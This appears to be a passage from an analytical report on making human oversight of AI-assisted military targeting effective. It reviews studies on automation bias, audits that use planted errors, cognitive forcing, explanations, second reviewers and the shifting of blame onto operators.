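Several groups have drawn up conditions for effective human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a supervisor must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, have control over their own actions and intend to reduce the risk. A job too dull for anyone to concentrate on fails the condition of self-control, however good the person's intentions. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of a British defence laboratory, describes six dimensions that a NATO research team developed for military AI. They include time, freedom of choice, understanding of the situation and the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do. The paper treats each as a matter of degree.

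These lists overlap with the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for designers. For someone who approves targets, they can be reduced to five needs that a force could audit:

| Need | Weak evidence that the approver has it | Better audit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Average minutes per nomination | Compare scores at different speeds |
| Independent information | A second database is available | Plant errors that only an outside source reveals |
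| Competence | A training certificate | Have approvers identify known sites without the software and explain what its score means |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | A rule that allows refusal | Follow up what happened to refused targets and to the officers who refused them |
| Feedback | Damage assessments exist | Count how many approvals came back to the approver with evidence of what the target really was |

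People can have authority on paper that is hard to use in practice, as the EDPS's civilian cases show. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to people on benefits, staff had performance targets that rewarded them for the number of notices they issued. The EDPS says many staff processed them without a proper review. A goal such as the 18th Airborne Corps's 1,000 targeting decisions an hour could put similar pressure on officers, even if nobody tells them not to refuse targets.

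An approver may also defer to the organisation's wishes without being threatened. The EDPS describes field experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair advice than the unfair, and tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. An officer whose commander wants more strikes is under a comparable influence, although the experiments did not involve decisions about force.

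Software makers can't fix such problems alone. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that automation bias also depends on motivation, working conditions and other factors that the organisation using the software controls. The EU's AI Act nevertheless gives the software's provider the duty to make supervisors aware of the bias. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, but an army that buys targeting software divides the work with its supplier in much the same way.

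### Planting known errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether oversight works. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether there is a stop button and whether somebody has warned the supervisor about trusting AI too much. In an empirical test, people supervise the system for a set time while testers record whether they catch and correct its wrong outputs. Checklists are inexpensive, but an oversight arrangement that gives an officer 43 seconds per target could pass one. Tests produce direct evidence of whether oversight works, but they require specialists, the results may not apply elsewhere, and it is unclear how often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes.

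For targeting, a test could use sites that the force already knows well. Testers would write up a bakery as a weapons store in the software's usual format and put it in the queue among ordinary nominations. They would also include known valid targets to measure how many correct nominations the reviewers reject. This is fairly safe in an exercise, but a live queue would require a technical block that no approval could lift, since the Patriot crews' experience shows how easily an order can have unintended effects.

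Testers should vary where the evidence of an error is. Suppose they plant ten errors visible in the target file and ten that only a newer satellite image would reveal, and reviewers catch nine of the first ten but none of the others. As in the Minab case, giving reviewers more time with the file would barely help, but giving them newer images might.

A small test gives only a rough result. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. Planting many more errors would make them unrealistically common and put reviewers on their guard. At one planted error per 100 nominations, a unit that reviews 200 a day would need ten days to see 20. A reviewer who catches all 20 would also have an infinite d′, which is absurd. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds a half to the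 number caught and one to the total, giving 20.5 out of 21, or 98 percent.

Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake that testers have thought of, so a force should also investigate a random sample of real nominations, including some that officers rejected. Reviewers who know about a one-off test may look harder than usual, which would make the results better than their normal performance. If testers keep planting errors indefinitely, that extra care becomes part of the reviewers' normal work.

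The test should cover more than the last person in the chain. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes control that a team shares. The crew of a Reaper drone may include a pilot, a sensor operator, a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst, who each see part of the situation and have to tell the others about it. If testers plant 20 errors at the start of such a chain, analysts might stop 15 and the final approver none of the other five. The team would have considerable control over wrong nominations, but the final approver would have contributed none of it.

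### Working with AI that is better or worse than the reviewer

Most evidence on how to improve people's use of AI advice comes from outside the military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. The results below are in standard deviations so that they can be compared across tasks.

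| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, where people did better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI did better than people alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone got 81 percent right, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. When the same researchers tested detection of fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 percent right, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent.

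These results don't justify removing approvers as soon as the software outperforms them, because many of the experiments measured accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. By that measure, even reviewer A is worse than no review. The results are better evidence for giving approvers work they do better than the software, such as checking sources it can't use. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so few results this could easily be chance.

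### Judging first and other ways to make people think

One remedy is to make people think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

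| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Made to pause or think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

A forced pause more than tripled people's success rate when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall success was almost the same, so the pause must have reduced the benefit of correct advice. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, people who had to pause succeeded about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the advice immediately. An army might accept that trade-off if it considers a wrong attack much worse than a lost target.

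The three ways of making people pause did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting 30 seconds. The West Point cadets also answered before they saw any advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first. Officers could still try answering first. They could look at the images of a building without the label or score and write down what they think it is before opening the nomination.

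Such methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the prompts that reduce overreliance most also tend to frustrate users. An officer with 2,000 nominations might soon learn to click through the prompts. But what users like is a poor guide to what works. In the meal experiment, people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

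### Explanations, training and second reviewers

Explanations are popular with designers but have a disappointing record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In a November 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of advice that people handled correctly by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept advice in general, which helps as long as most of it is right.

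A simple explanation can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices got worse when they received wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations.

Explanations may help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants and reports that explanations reduced overreliance only if verifying the advice took less effort than solving the task unaided. An explanation such as "Activity matches known weapons stores" gives an officer little to verify. "Lorries unloaded here on these three nights", with links to the dated images, would let the officer check the images for signs of a harmless cargo, such as sacks of flour.

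The evidence on training is also mixed. The EDPS summarises a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, and wrong AI suggestions made them significantly less accurate regardless of experience. Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits from both training and confidence scores. Practice in recognising targets probably helps approvers more than a class on automation bias, as the comparison of cadets with civilians suggested.

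A second reviewer can help if the two work independently. Suppose two people, each as good as A, review all 200 nominations separately, and either can stop an attack. Each misses a fifth of the wrong nominations. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one in 25, so the average number of wrong attacks falls from four to less than one. They also reject 19 percent of the right nominations, about 34 instead of 18, but their score still rises from 0.7 to 0.77. Two reviewers like B would still score 0.

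The gain from a second review shrinks if both reviewers see the same misleading file, and disappears if the second reviewer copies the first one's decision. If the force still has only three reviewers, reviewing every nomination twice also halves the time for each review, from 7.2 minutes to 3.6. It may be better to require a second review only for fixed sites near civilians, and to give the second reviewer different sources.

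Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that second opinions and making people think first were among the methods that helped. They found no effect for several kinds of explanation or for showing the AI's uncertainty. Twenty experiments used laypeople or online workers, and seven used simulated AI. An army has reason to try the more promising methods first, but it would have to test them on its own officers, with realistic nominations and at the pace they will face in war.

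### When a weak check justifies bad software

Requiring human approval can do harm if it makes people accept software they would otherwise reject. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies from around the world. He argues that people often can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and their suppliers use flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. He would require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

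Green wrote about civilian government, but NATO researchers and diplomats have a similar worry about weapons. Boardman and McNeish call it "nominal human control" when a person is included mainly to satisfy a policy and lacks the time, understanding or power to influence the system.

Imperfect review can still prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and reviewer A stops 16 of 20 wrong attacks. If the force abolished A's job because A misses the other four, those 16 attacks would go ahead too.

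Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the force would have done without a reviewer. If it would have attacked all 200 targets anyway, A prevents 16 wrong attacks and B prevents two, although B does no better than chance. But suppose the commander would have used a higher cut-off score without a reviewer, leaving 100 nominations, two of them wrong. Because a reviewer will check the list, the commander instead accepts the longer one, which has 20 wrong nominations.

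| Arrangement | Right targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter list, no reviewer | 98 | 2 |
| Longer list, reviewer A | 162 | 4 |
| Longer list, reviewer B | 162 | 18 |

Even with a good reviewer like A, the longer list leads to twice as many wrong attacks as the stricter one. Some commanders would accept that for 64 more right targets, but they could not claim that A makes the process safer. With reviewer B, there are nine times as many wrong attacks, because the force uses the human check to justify the longer list. Green's argument is strongest where the check is weak and the force relies on it to justify less accurate software. It doesn't show that a force should remove a check that works. His demand for evidence before adoption is a good reason to measure reviewers' scores before a war.

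### Blame for the nearest operator

A weak check can also protect the organisation from blame. Elish (2019) named *Moral Crumple Zones* after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

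One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room did not directly display the cooling water level, which the operators misjudged because an auxiliary tank remained full. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Early news reports still focused on human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

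Elish studied a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so the work can't show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere. Operators are sometimes at fault, and those at Three Mile Island did contribute to the accident. But the reprimand that an Army board recommended after a Patriot shot down an F-18 fits the pattern of misplaced blame.

An officer who approves a bakery as a target after 43 seconds could easily end up in the same position, because the approval carries the officer's name but may not name the people who set the pace and bought the software. Results from planted errors would help investigators divide the blame more fairly. If one reviewer scores far below colleagues who have the same time and information, that person may need training or a different job. If everyone scores near zero at 43 seconds, the procedure is at fault, and a commander who has seen the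 scores and leaves the pace unchanged is responsible for the wrong attacks that follow.
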